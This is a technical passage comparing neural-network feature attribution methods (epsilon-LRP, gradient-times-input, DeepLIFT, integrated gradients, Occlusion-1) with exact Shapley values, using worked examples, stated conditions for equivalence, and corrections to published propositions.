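The result also makes LRP easier to program. Ancona and colleagues give a few lines of TensorFlow code that replace a unit's derivative with its output divided by its input. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, change the forward pass instead. They rewrite each activation as z · [h(z)/z] and tell PyTorch to treat the bracket as a constant. The network's output stays the same, but ordinary backpropagation now uses h(z)/z as the slope. They implemented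 AttnLRP, a variant for transformers, this way. On BERT, it ran nearly twice as fast as a toolbox that computes relevance explicitly at each layer, and on a Llama 3.2 model with a billion parameters it ran about 1.6 times as fast. To check the code, they suggest setting all biases to zero, since the relevance must then sum to the output.

### Networks in which the methods coincide

Two methods give the same attributions if they use the same slope at every unit and multiply by the same quantity. For a ReLU, h(z)/z and the derivative are both 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Epsilon-LRP therefore equals gradient-times-input in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, with or without biases, if ε is negligible. This is the first half of Ancona and colleagues' Proposition 3.

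Two groups had already proved this equivalence in 2016. Shrikumar and colleagues followed the relevance through two successive layers and showed that the activations of the middle layer cancel. They stated the result for all piecewise linear activations, which is slightly too broad, because the ratio h(z)/z equals the derivative only on pieces whose line passes through the origin. A leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope below zero, meets this condition, but a unit that outputs z between −1 and 1 and stays constant outside that range does not. At z = 3 that unit outputs 1, so its derivative is 0 but the ratio is 1/3. Shrikumar and colleagues also pointed out that the relevance at the output has to equal the activation there, so for a network that ends in a sigmoid or softmax, they apply gradient-times-input to the linear value before it.

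The induction proof in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) covers ReLUs and max pooling. It treats each bias as the weight of an extra input whose value is always 1, so the gradient-times-input attributions of the features and biases together sum exactly to the output. In the two-unit network, these attributions are 2, 5, 2 and −2, which sum to the output of 7.

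Derivatives depend only on the function a network computes, so the equivalence with gradient-times-input means that epsilon-LRP satisfies implementation invariance in ReLU networks wherever the derivative exists. Epsilon-LRP does not have this property in general. Sundararajan and colleagues describe two equivalent networks for which the Rescale rule gives different attributions, but epsilon-LRP assigns 3 and −1 to the inputs in both. These values sum to 2, although the output rises only from 0 to 1.

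It also means that epsilon-LRP multiplies by the raw input values. Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with 200 hidden ReLUs on images of handwritten digits with random noise of increasing strength. Without noise, the z-rule produced very crisp heatmaps, partly because the background pixels were zero and so received no relevance. With more noise, the heatmaps deteriorated, while maps of the plain gradient stayed fairly stable. They conclude that the z-rule validly decomposes what the network computes, but implicitly assumes that everything in the input is signal.

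By the second half of Proposition 3, epsilon-LRP equals DeepLIFT if the network has no biases, every nonlinearity satisfies h(0) = 0, and the baseline is all zeros. Every hidden unit then has a reference activation of zero, so the Rescale slope [h(z) − h(z⁰)]/(z − z⁰) reduces to h(z)/z. The equality holds for tanh units as well as ReLUs, and the attributions sum to the output because the baseline output is zero.

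In a ReLU network without biases, all three methods agree. Scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor without switching any unit on or off, so the line from zero to the input lies in a single linear region, where the gradient is constant. Samek and colleagues describe the result as a first-order Taylor expansion around a copy of the input scaled down almost to zero. They warn that a reference point so far from the input gives the prediction too little context and can lead to spurious negative relevance.

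Agreement between the three methods is therefore not evidence that they are accurate. The running example meets every condition, but the attributions the methods share are not the exact Shapley values. The exact values also depend on mixed inputs that lie off this line and can fall in other linear regions.

### What happens when a condition fails

The effect of each condition is clearest in units with a single feature, because the feature's exact Shapley value is then the change in output from the baseline.

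| Unit and input | Gradient-times-input | Epsilon-LRP | DeepLIFT, zero baseline | Exact Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) at x = 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU(x) at x = 1, with ε = 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 1 | 1 |
| GELU(x) at x = −1 | 0.08 | −0.16 | −0.16 | −0.16 |

In the first row, the unit's sum and output are both 2. The ratio used by epsilon-LRP and the derivative used by gradient-times-input are therefore both 1, and multiplying by the input of 3 gives 3. DeepLIFT compares this run with the baseline, where the sum is −1 and the output is 0. Its slope is 2/3, which gives the correct value of 2. The methods can still agree when a unit has a bias. For ReLU(x + 1) at x = 3, all three give 3, because the unit is on at both the baseline and the input. In a ReLU network with an all-zeros baseline, DeepLIFT can differ from the other two only if some unit switches on or off between the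 baseline and the input.

A different baseline also separates the methods. It changes DeepLIFT's attributions, but epsilon-LRP and gradient-times-input have no such setting.

In the second row, ε reduces the attribution by a factor of z/(z + ε), or about 0.91. This happens at every layer, so after ten layers of units whose sums are all 1, only 39% of the relevance is left. A very large ε absorbs almost all of it, as Bach and colleagues note. Units with smaller sums lose a larger share of their relevance. The factor is 0.99 for a unit with a sum of 10 but 0.5 for one with a sum of 0.1. In the two-unit network, setting ε to 1 changes the attributions from 2, 5 and 2 to about 0.9, 3.1 and 1.8. The first and third features were tied, but now the third gets twice as much as the first because its positive relevance comes from h₂, which has the larger sum.

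*Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) optimizes LRP heatmaps and gets better results with a nonzero ε, because gradient-times-input is noisy in deep networks. It describes the epsilon rule in ReLU networks as backpropagation with an "attenuated step" in place of the usual ReLU derivative of 0 or 1. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used ε = 0.1 at every layer of a ReLU network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, a small chaotic model with three variables. The scores resembled gradient-times-input but were smoother. Any difference between epsilon-LRP and gradient-times-input in a ReLU network is therefore an effect of ε, so a report of one should state the value of ε.

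The third row uses GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in language models. GELU(z) equals z multiplied by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The ratio h(z)/z is thus Φ(z), which is always positive and is 0.159 at z = −1. The derivative, however, is negative for every z below about −0.75, where GELU rises back toward zero as z decreases, and it is −0.083 at z = −1. Moving x from 0 to −1 lowers the output by 0.16. Epsilon-LRP and DeepLIFT both give the feature an attribution of −0.16, while gradient-times-input gives it a positive one. Epsilon-LRP and DeepLIFT can disagree with each other when h(0) ≠ 0, as with the sigmoid, because h(z)/z then grows without limit near zero.

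In practice, the methods can differ considerably on language models. Arras and colleagues used about 28,000 Wikipedia sentences in which a model had to choose between the singular and plural form of a verb. Each sentence had at least one distracting noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. They explained the difference between the model's scores for the two forms and checked whether part of the subject was among the two highest-ranked tokens.

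| | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| Gradient-times-input | 29% | 26% | 37% |
| Random attributions | 8% | 28% | 24% |

On GPT-2 small, gradient-times-input did no better than chance. This result can't be attributed to the activation function alone, because LRP for these models also treats the attention weights and part of each normalization layer as constants, and the experiment doesn't test these changes separately. But it does show that the equivalence in ReLU networks doesn't extend to language models.

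### The statement in the SHAP paper

In the SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee write that LRP is equivalent to DeepLIFT with the reference activations of all neurons fixed to zero, and they credit the observation to Shrikumar and colleagues. The original claim in the 2016 preprint is only that the two methods give similar results if all reference activations are zero, as happens when all the biases and reference inputs are zero.

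The difference matters because the baseline run determines the reference activations of hidden units, and in a network with biases these are usually not zero, even for an all-zeros input. Setting them to zero anyway, along with the sums before the nonlinearities, would make the Rescale slope h(z)/z, as in epsilon-LRP, but the attributions would no longer explain the change from any input the network could receive. For ReLU(x − 1) at x = 3, the attribution would be 3, but the output changes by only 2 from its value at x = 0. This violates the efficiency property that Lundberg and Lee's framework requires.

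Epsilon-LRP with a negligible ε equals DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with an all-zeros baseline, in a network without biases whose nonlinearities all satisfy h(0) = 0. The equivalence does not apply to several other LRP rules, so a statement of it has to specify epsilon-LRP.

### LRP rules outside the equivalence

The alpha-beta rule divides a unit's relevance separately among its positive and negative contributions:

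R(i ← j) = (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ,

where zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the totals of the positive and the negative contributions. This is the form in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0. Bach and colleagues wrote the second term with a plus sign and required α + β = 1, so the same setting has a β of the opposite sign in their paper. The gamma rule keeps a single denominator but replaces each weight w with w + γw⁺, where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With positive inputs, this enlarges the positive contributions and leaves the negative ones as they are.

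In the running example, where the contributions are 2, 1 and −2 and the relevance is 1, the rules give:

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, negligible ε | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 4/3 | 2/3 | −1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Exact Shapley value | 4/3 | 5/6 | −7/6 |

With γ = 0, the gamma rule is the z-rule. As γ grows, it approaches the alpha-beta rule with β = 0, a limit that *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) lists as a known result.

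The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 happens to match DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule here. RevealCancel uses the ReLU to calculate the credit for the positive and negative inputs, whereas α and β are fixed in advance. If x₃ is 1 instead of 2, the exact Shapley values are 11/6, 5/6 and −2/3. RevealCancel gives 5/3, 5/6 and −1/2, which is close, but the alpha-beta rule gives 8/3, 4/3 and −2.

Ancona and colleagues' result does not cover the alpha-beta and gamma rules, because it changes only the slopes of the nonlinearities and leaves the weights alone. These rules treat a weight differently according to the sign of the contribution, so no single slope per unit can reproduce them. They can still run on ordinary backpropagation software, as Arras and colleagues prove for α = 1 and β = 0 by rewriting the linear layer in the same way as they rewrite activations. But the gradient the software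 then computes is no longer the network's own, and the rule does not reduce to gradient-times-input even if every unit is a ReLU.

The exceptions matter because people use them widely, especially for images. A heatmap labelled only "LRP" could come from any LRP rule. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) states that favouring positive contributions makes explanations more robust. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) recommends the gamma rule for some layers and the epsilon rule or LRP-0 for others. According to Sarpong and Commey, such combinations are more faithful to the model in practice than any single rule. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares four rules on one fixed model, so any difference between the explanations must come from the rule.

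### The Sensitivity-n experiments

Ancona and colleagues also compared the methods on networks typical of 2017, starting with a convolutional network with sigmoid units and an image of a handwritten 0. Integrated gradients gave high attributions to the empty centre of the digit. Occlusion-1, which sets one feature at a time to zero and records the change in output, did not. The researchers then removed pixels in the order each method ranked them. Occlusion-1's ranking had the larger effect at first, but integrated gradients' ranking overtook it after about 20 pixels, because the empty pixels matter much more in combination than individually.

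To test this systematically, Ancona and colleagues defined a property called Sensitivity-n. An attribution method satisfies it if, for every set of n features, the attributions sum to the change in output when all n features are set to zero. When n is the total number of features, this is efficiency with an all-zeros baseline. Occlusion-1 satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction, but no method satisfies the property for every n unless the model behaves linearly. They therefore measured the correlation between the summed attributions and the change in output. For each n, from one feature to about 80% of them, they drew 100 random sets of features per input, computed this correlation, and averaged it over 1,000 inputs from each dataset.

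A high correlation does not mean that the attributions are close to Shapley values, as the running example shows.

| Features set to zero | Change in output | Sum for the three fast methods | Sum of exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 2 | 4/3 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| x₃ | −2 | −2 | −7/6 |
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | 3 | 13/6 |
| x₁, x₃ | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| x₂, x₃ | −1 | −1 | −1/3 |

For single features, the Shapley values correlate slightly better with the change in output than the fast methods do (0.98 against 0.97). The fast methods correlate slightly better for pairs (0.96 against 0.94), even though they approximate the Shapley values with large errors.

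The experiments covered images and text.

| Data | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Two hidden layers of 512 units | 97.9–98.1% |
| MNIST digits | Convolutional, two convolutional layers | 98.6–99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Convolutional, four convolutional layers | 80.5% |
| ImageNet photographs | Inception V3, already trained | 95.9% |
| IMDB film reviews | One hidden layer of 250 units | 87.3% |
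| IMDB film reviews | LSTM, a recurrent network with gates | 87.3% |

Each MNIST network came in four versions, with ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus units (softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU that is above zero everywhere). The CIFAR-10 network and the simpler of the two text models used ReLUs. The image data ran from −1 to 1, so setting a pixel to zero made it mid-grey, not black.

Occlusion-1 best identified the few most important features, but its correlation fell steadily as n increased in every experiment. It was also much slower than the backward methods. For larger sets of features, Ancona and colleagues prefer integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP. In some cases, such as the fully connected MNIST network with tanh units, gradient-times-input came closer to Occlusion-1 than the other backward methods did.

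Epsilon-LRP matched gradient-times-input in the ReLU networks, as the proof requires, but failed with sigmoid and softplus units. Except in the LSTM, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients gave very similar results in most networks, which suggests that DeepLIFT is a good, faster substitute. On Inception V3, by far the deepest network in the study, all the backward methods were poor at predicting whether a pixel raised or lowered the output, and their heatmaps were noisy. On the simpler IMDB model, all the methods agreed and the correlation was close to its maximum for almost every n. Ancona and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had learned a nearly linear function, with each word contributing independently.

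## Which results need the network to be linear

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. All the inputs that turn on the same units form one linear region, and within that region the network computes a fixed weighted sum of the features plus a constant. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) explains that these regions are convex polytopes and that a finite number of them cover the input space.

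Some results about the fast methods hold in every region, while others hold only if the network has no biases. Agreement with the Shapley value is harder to get because it depends on the mixed inputs, which can lie in many regions.

| Kind of result | Result | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|---|
| Holds at every input | Epsilon-LRP = gradient-times-input | Only ReLUs, negligible ε; biases allowed |
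| Needs zero biases | Epsilon-LRP = Rescale rule with an all-zeros baseline | No biases, h(0) = 0 |
| Needs zero biases | Gradient-times-input sums to the output | No biases, only ReLUs |
| Needs zero biases | Gradient-times-input = integrated gradients with an all-zeros baseline | No biases, only ReLUs |
| Agreement with the Shapley value | Gradient times input difference = exact Shapley value | All mixed inputs in one linear region |
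| Agreement with the Shapley value | Rescale rule = exact Shapley value, for a single unit | h is linear or quadratic over the sums that the mixed inputs produce |

The first two rows of the table are Ancona and colleagues' Proposition 3. Integrated gradients averages the gradient between the baseline and the input, then multiplies it by the difference between the input and the baseline. The results that involve a gradient apply only where the gradient exists, which excludes inputs where a unit's sum is exactly zero.

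### Mixed inputs in one linear region

Suppose that the baseline, the actual input and every mixed input lie in the same linear region. For all of them, the network computes f(u) = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ + c with the same weights and the same constant. The Shapley value depends on the network's outputs only at these inputs, so the formula for linear models applies:

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

Since wᵢ is the gradient at the actual input, the gradient times the input difference is the exact Shapley value. The Rescale rule gives the same value because each ReLU is either on in both runs (multiplier 1) or off in both (multiplier 0).

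The running example, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃) at (2, 1, 2) with an all-zeros baseline, does not meet the linearity condition. The sum inside the ReLU is 3 when only x₁ and x₂ have switched from their baseline values to their input values, and −2 when only x₃ has, so the ReLU passes the first sum through unchanged and sets the second to zero. As a result, the gradient times the input difference gives 2, 1 and −2 for the three inputs, while the Shapley values are 4/3, 5/6 and −7/6.

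With a baseline of (2, 1, 1) and an input of (2.1, 1.1, 0.9), the sum stays between 2 and 2.3 for all eight mixed inputs. Multiplying the differences (0.1, 0.1, −0.1) by the weights (1, 1, −1) gives each feature exactly 0.1. Gradient-times-input would give 2.1, 1.1 and −0.9 because it always uses a baseline of zero.

The gradient and the Rescale rule can differ from the exact Shapley values even when the baseline and the input lie in the same linear region. For the unit max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃), with baseline (1, 0, 0) and input (2, 1, 2), the sum is 1 at both points and the unit is on. The gradient times the change in input gives 1, 1 and −2, as does the Rescale rule. The exact values are 5/6, 5/6 and −5/3, because Shapley values average over all orders of switching the inputs, and switching x₃ first takes the sum to −1, which turns the unit off.

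We can check the condition with one test per hidden unit, without running the network on all 2ⁿ mixed inputs. The lowest sum a first-layer unit can reach is its baseline sum plus all the negative weighted changes, and the highest is the baseline sum plus all the positive ones. If both have the same sign, the unit never switches on or off. If this is true of every first-layer unit, the sums in the second layer are linear functions of the features over all the mixed inputs, and the same test works there with the combined weights. *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow* (Villani and Schoots, 2023) gives the recursion for these weights, which multiplies the weight matrices of successive layers, leaving out the units that are off.

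The condition is stricter than good accuracy requires, especially for units with many inputs. Suppose a unit has a baseline sum of 20 and 100 changing inputs, half of which raise the sum by 1 and half of which lower it by 1. The lowest possible sum is −30, so the unit does not meet the condition. But halfway through changing the inputs in a random order, the sum has a standard deviation of only about 5, so it would have to fall by four standard deviations to turn the unit off. Almost no orders turn the unit off, so the linear formula is very nearly exact.

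*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proposes computing exact local Shapley values from the linear model of the region around an input. The values are exact for that linear model, but they are exact for the network only if the inputs that mix features of the original and the baseline also stay in the region. This is unlikely with a distant baseline such as a black image.

With a single baseline, the Shapley values of a ReLU network are piecewise linear in the input, since they are weighted sums of the network's outputs when some features come from the input and the rest from the baseline. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that interventional Shapley values, which average over data instead, can be curved even for a ReLU applied to one linear function. For example, if x₂ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the average of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) over x₂ is (1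 + x₁)²/4 for x₁ in the same range. The gradient is constant within each linear region, so multiplying it by the difference from the mean gives a straight line there and cannot match this curve.

### Networks without biases

A ReLU network without biases scales with its input: f(kx) = k·f(x) for every k > 0. Multiplying the input by k multiplies every sum in the first layer by k, and since ReLU(kz) = k·ReLU(z), the factor passes through each layer to the output. Differentiating both sides with respect to k and then setting k = 1 gives

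x₁·∂f/∂x₁ + … + xₙ·∂f/∂xₙ = f(x).

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) derives the identity from this scaling property. The identity's left side is the sum of the gradient-times-input attributions. Because the network outputs zero for an all-zeros input, this sum equals the change in output from that baseline, so gradient-times-input satisfies the Shapley efficiency axiom.

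Efficiency constrains only the sum of the attributions, so individual attributions can still be far from the Shapley values. The network ReLU(100x₁ − 99x₂) outputs 1 at (1, 1), and gradient-times-input gives 100 and −99. The exact Shapley values, with a baseline of (0, 0), are 50.5 and −49.5, because x₂ has no effect if it changes from 0 to 1 before x₁ does. With weights of a and −(a − 1), the output at (1, 1) is still 1, but the error for each feature is (a − 1)/2, which grows without limit as a increases.

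The scaling argument also covers leaky ReLUs and max pooling, but not layers that multiply two linear functions of the input. Scaling the input by k multiplies such a product by k², so the gradient-times-input attributions sum to twice the output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) halves the gradient in the gated layers of language models for this reason.

If a ReLU network has biases b₁, …, b_F, their attributions form a second part of the sum:

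f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ·∂f/∂bⱼ.

*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) notes that the second sum is constant within each linear region. The sum changes only when a unit switches on or off, and it can be large. Srinivas and Fleuret counted the running averages in batch normalization, a layer that rescales activations, as implicit biases and found that these are often much larger than the explicit ones.

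One response is to train networks without biases. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) removes the bias from every layer. The gradient is then constant on the line from zero to the input, so gradient-times-input equals integrated gradients and takes a single gradient computation. On ImageNet, removing the biases reduced accuracy only marginally. Such a network must output zero for an all-zeros input, which may be a drawback. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) points out that the input attributions alone account for the whole class score in a network without biases. Neither result brings the attributions closer to Shapley values, since integrated gradients can differ from Shapley values just as much.

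Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that, for piecewise linear functions in general, no attribution can both account for the output and stay the same throughout a linear region. A linear function of D features has D slopes and a constant, but an attribution has only D numbers. Their example is a function equal to x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, to 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and to 0 otherwise, with an all-zeros baseline.

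| Input | Integrated gradients | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 and 3.5 | 3 and 3 |
| (2, 2) | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 and 6 | 8 and 8 |

All three inputs are in the region where x₁ has the larger slope, yet integrated gradients ranks x₂ first for one of them. Srinivas and Fleuret find this counter-intuitive, but an attribution relative to a baseline has to account for the whole change in output from that baseline, and part of that change took place where x₂ had the larger slope. The Shapley values are equal because switching only one feature leads to the third region, where the output is 0, so neither feature changes the output alone.

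### Quadratic and cubic units

The Rescale rule can be exact for a nonlinear unit. Let h(z) = pz² + qz + r, and write cᵢ = wᵢΔxᵢ for the weighted change of input i and C for the sum of these changes. The output changes by

Δy = (2pz⁰ + q)C + pC².

The first term is linear, so the Shapley value gives input i its own part, (2pz⁰ + q)cᵢ. Expanding C² gives a square cᵢ² for each input and a product 2cᵢcⱼ for each pair. Input i keeps its own square and receives half of each product that involves it, for a total of cᵢ² + Σⱼ cᵢcⱼ = cᵢC, where j runs over the other inputs. Its Shapley value is therefore

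φᵢ = cᵢ(2pz⁰ + q + pC) = cᵢ · Δy/C,

which is exactly what the Rescale rule gives when C is not zero. The result holds for any number of inputs and any baseline.

The Rescale rule and Shapley values stop agreeing at the third order. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 2) with an all-zeros baseline, the sum rises from 0 to 3 and the output from 0 to 27. The multiplier is therefore 27 / 3 = 9, and the Rescale rule gives 9 to x₁ and 18 to x₂. Switching x₁ from its baseline to its actual value adds 1 if x₁ switches first and 27 − 8 = 19 if it switches second. Its Shapley value is the average, 10, which leaves 17 for x₂. Gradient-times-input is already wrong at the second order. For (x₁ + x₂)² at the same input, it gives 6 and 12, twice the Shapley values of 3 and 6. For the cube, it gives 27 and 54.

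For a smooth function h, the Rescale rule's error therefore shrinks quickly as the input approaches the baseline. With two inputs, the leading error term for the first is h‴(z⁰)·c₁c₂(c₁ − c₂)/12, where h‴ is the third derivative. Halving c₁ and c₂ divides this term by eight. For tanh(x₁ + x₂) at (0.1, 0.2), the rule attributes 0.0971 to x₁, and the exact Shapley value is 0.0968. But for a ReLU at its threshold, halving the input in the running example only halves the error, so the relative error stays the same however small the changes are.

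These results apply to a single unit. Two quadratic units in a row form a fourth-order function, and chaining their multipliers introduces errors even though each multiplier is exact, as with (x₁ + x₂)⁴.

### Proposition 4

Ancona and colleagues' Proposition 4 might seem to contradict this. It states that gradient-times-input, epsilon-LRP, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, integrated gradients and Occlusion-1 satisfy Sensitivity-n, the property behind their experiments, for every n if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. It also states that all five methods are equivalent in that case.

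The "if" part is straightforward. In a linear model f(x) = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b, all five methods attribute aᵢxᵢ to feature i when the baseline is all zeros. Setting a group of features to zero removes exactly their terms from the output.

The proof of the "only if" part relies on the claim that any nonlinear model has two features where removing both changes the output by a different amount from the sum of the changes when each is removed alone. Each feature has only one attribution, so the attributions cannot match both the separate changes and the joint one. This follows if such a pair exists, but a nonlinear model need not have one.

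The network ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) is nonlinear, but its features do not interact. All five methods attribute ReLU(x₁) to x₁ and ReLU(x₂) to x₂, and these attributions satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n wherever the gradient exists. The statement is therefore too strong unless "behaves linearly" includes this case.

Testing pairs of features can also miss an interaction. The network 1 + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1) outputs 3 at (1, 1, 1). Setting one feature to zero lowers the output by 1, and setting two to zero lowers it by 2, so every pair passes. But setting all three to zero also lowers it by only 2, not 3. Sensitivity-n therefore fails, as the proposition claims, but it fails at n = 3, not at n = 1 or 2 as the proof implies.

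We can repair the result by stating it for the mixed inputs of one prediction. If attributions a₁, …, aₙ satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n, then the output on the mixed input for any set S is

v(S) = f(0) + the sum of aᵢ over the features in S.

Each feature adds the same amount to the output, whatever order the features are added in, so its attribution aᵢ must be its Shapley value. Conversely, if the features' effects add up in this way, the Shapley values satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n. The effects must add up, but each can be a nonlinear function of its own feature.

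If features interact, no list of one number per feature, including the exact Shapley values, can predict the output for every mixed input. For (x₁ + x₂)² at (1, 2), the Rescale rule and the Shapley value both give x₁ an attribution of 3, but setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 5. So a method can violate Sensitivity-n and still match the Shapley value exactly. The methods also agree with each other on ReLU networks without biases, which are not linear. The near-perfect correlations on the simpler film review model are evidence that the words' effects nearly add up, but not that each effect is linear.

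### How each method divides interactions

A Taylor expansion shows in more detail where the methods differ. It writes the change in output as a sum of products of the input differences dᵢ = xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Terms such as d₁ and d₁² describe a feature's independent effect, and terms such as d₁d₂ and d₁²d₂ describe interactions. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2020) rewrote seven methods as rules for dividing these terms. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) extended the analysis to fourteen, and the 2023 paper by Deng and colleagues gives the rules in the form below.

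| Method | What a feature receives from interaction terms |
|---|---|
| Shapley value | An equal share of every term that contains it |
| Integrated gradients | A share in proportion to its power in the term |
| Rescale rule, within one layer | The same as integrated gradients |
| DeepSHAP, within one component | The same as the Shapley value |
| RevealCancel rule, within one layer | A share in proportion to its power among inputs of the same sign; a term with both signs first splits in half |
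| Occlusion-1 | The whole of every term that contains it |
| Alpha-beta LRP, within one layer | A share of terms that contain it and of some that do not |
| Gradient-times-input | Nothing |

The Shapley value divides a term equally among its features because the term is zero until the last of them has switched, and each feature is last in an equal share of the orders. The Rescale rule matches integrated gradients within a layer. Along the straight line from the baseline, the gradient of a unit's output with respect to input i is wᵢh′(z), where z is the weighted sum of the unit's inputs. All inputs to the unit share the same h′(z), so averaging the gradient along the line gives wᵢ times the change in output divided by the change in z, which is the multiplier the Rescale rule uses.

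In the cubic example, the expansion is d₁³ + 3d₁²d₂ + 3d₁d₂² + d₂³, whose terms are 1, 6, 12 and 8. The Shapley value splits the 6 and the 12 equally between the features, so x₁ gets 1 + 3 + 6 = 10. The Rescale rule splits them in proportion to each feature's power, so x₁ gets two-thirds of the 6 and one-third of the 12, for a total of 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. The Rescale rule is exact for quadratic units because the only possible second-order interaction is d₁d₂, where both features have a power of 1 and the two ways of splitting give the same result.

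Occlusion-1 counts an interaction once for each feature involved. In an example from the 2023 paper, a classifier scores how likely a scene is to be a study room using the formula 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present. With all three present, the score is 5. Occlusion-1 gives the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each, which add up to 9. The Shapley values are 11/3 for the book and 2/3 each for the desk and lamp.

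Gradient-times-input does not fit well in the same table, because its first-order terms come from an expansion around the actual input, while the other rows use an expansion around the baseline. For (x₁ + x₂)², the first-order terms are zero at an all-zeros baseline, but 6 and 12 at the input (1, 2). Gradient-times-input gives 6 and 12 as the attributions and omits the second-order term of −9, so they sum to 18 instead of the true change of 9.

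ReLUs are also a problem for the analysis because they have no Taylor expansion at their threshold. Deng and colleagues suggest reasoning about softplus, a smooth approximation, instead. But we don't need an expansion for the Shapley value. The 2023 paper proves that the interaction terms for a set of features add up to the set's Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory that depends only on the outputs for mixed inputs. For a pair of features i and j, the dividend is v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) when the baseline output is zero.

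In the running example, x₁, x₂ and x₃ have independent effects of 2, 1 and 0. The dividend is 0 for the pair x₁ and x₂, −2 for x₁ and x₃, −1 for x₂ and x₃, and 1 for all three together. Splitting each dividend equally among its inputs gives the exact Shapley values, which are 2 − 1 + 1/3 = 4/3 for x₁, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 for x₂, and −1 − 1/2 + 1/3 = −7/6 for x₃. The Rescale rule gives 2, 1 and −2 instead, because it assigns x₁ and x₂ only their independent effects and assigns the whole net interaction of −2 to x₃.

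Deng and colleagues changed their assessment of the Rescale rule between papers. The 2020 paper describes it as pooling all the higher-order terms and sharing them in proportion to the weighted changes, so that one feature receives part of another's independent effect, which they counted as an incorrect assignment. The 2023 paper describes the rule as splitting each term among the features in proportion to their powers, and finds that it satisfies all three of their principles. Both descriptions produce the same numbers. In the cubic example, a third of the pooled 27 is 9, and so is 1 + 4 + 4. The later description is more natural because its fractions do not depend on the input, but the changed assessment shows that whether a rule satisfies such principles can depend on how one groups the terms.

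The theorems for DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and most of the LRP rules treat the units of one layer as the inputs to the next, so even the later description does not determine how the Rescale rule divides interactions among the features in a whole network. The 2023 paper leaves these methods out of its numerical check for the same reason.

The 2020 paper tested DeepLIFT one layer at a time, on handwritten digits. Its formulas stopped at second-order terms because higher orders usually take too much computation. They reproduced DeepLIFT's attributions exactly for a quadratic model, but differed from them by an average of 2.35% for a fully connected network with sigmoid units and 32.76% for a convolutional network. The second-order expansion missed an average of 8.4% of the change in output in the fully connected network and 42% in the convolutional one. Deng and colleagues attribute the discrepancies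 mainly to the missing terms, those of third order and above. These are also the terms that the Rescale rule and the Shapley value can divide differently, so the rule's exactness for quadratic units is little reason to expect it to match the Shapley value in the convolutional network.

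## What is lost at saturated and thresholded units

A unit is saturated when changes in its input have little or no effect on its output. A tanh or sigmoid unit saturates when its summed input is far from zero, and a ReLU saturates when its summed input is negative. When only some of the mixed inputs saturate a unit, the fast methods can differ from the Shapley value and from each other.

### Inputs that can replace each other

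Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate saturation with a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until it reaches 1:

h = ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂)
y = 1 − h = min(1, i₁ + i₂).

Let the input be (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). From the baseline to the input, the sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1, so h falls from 1 to 0 and y rises from 0 to 1. The ReLU is off at the actual input, so the gradient is zero and gradient-times-input gives both inputs 0. Occlusion-1 also gives both inputs 0, because y stays at 1 when we set only one of them to zero.

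The Rescale multiplier of the ReLU is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 1/2. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so their signs cancel and each input gets 1/2. This is also the exact Shapley value, because whichever input switches first raises y by 1 and the other adds nothing.

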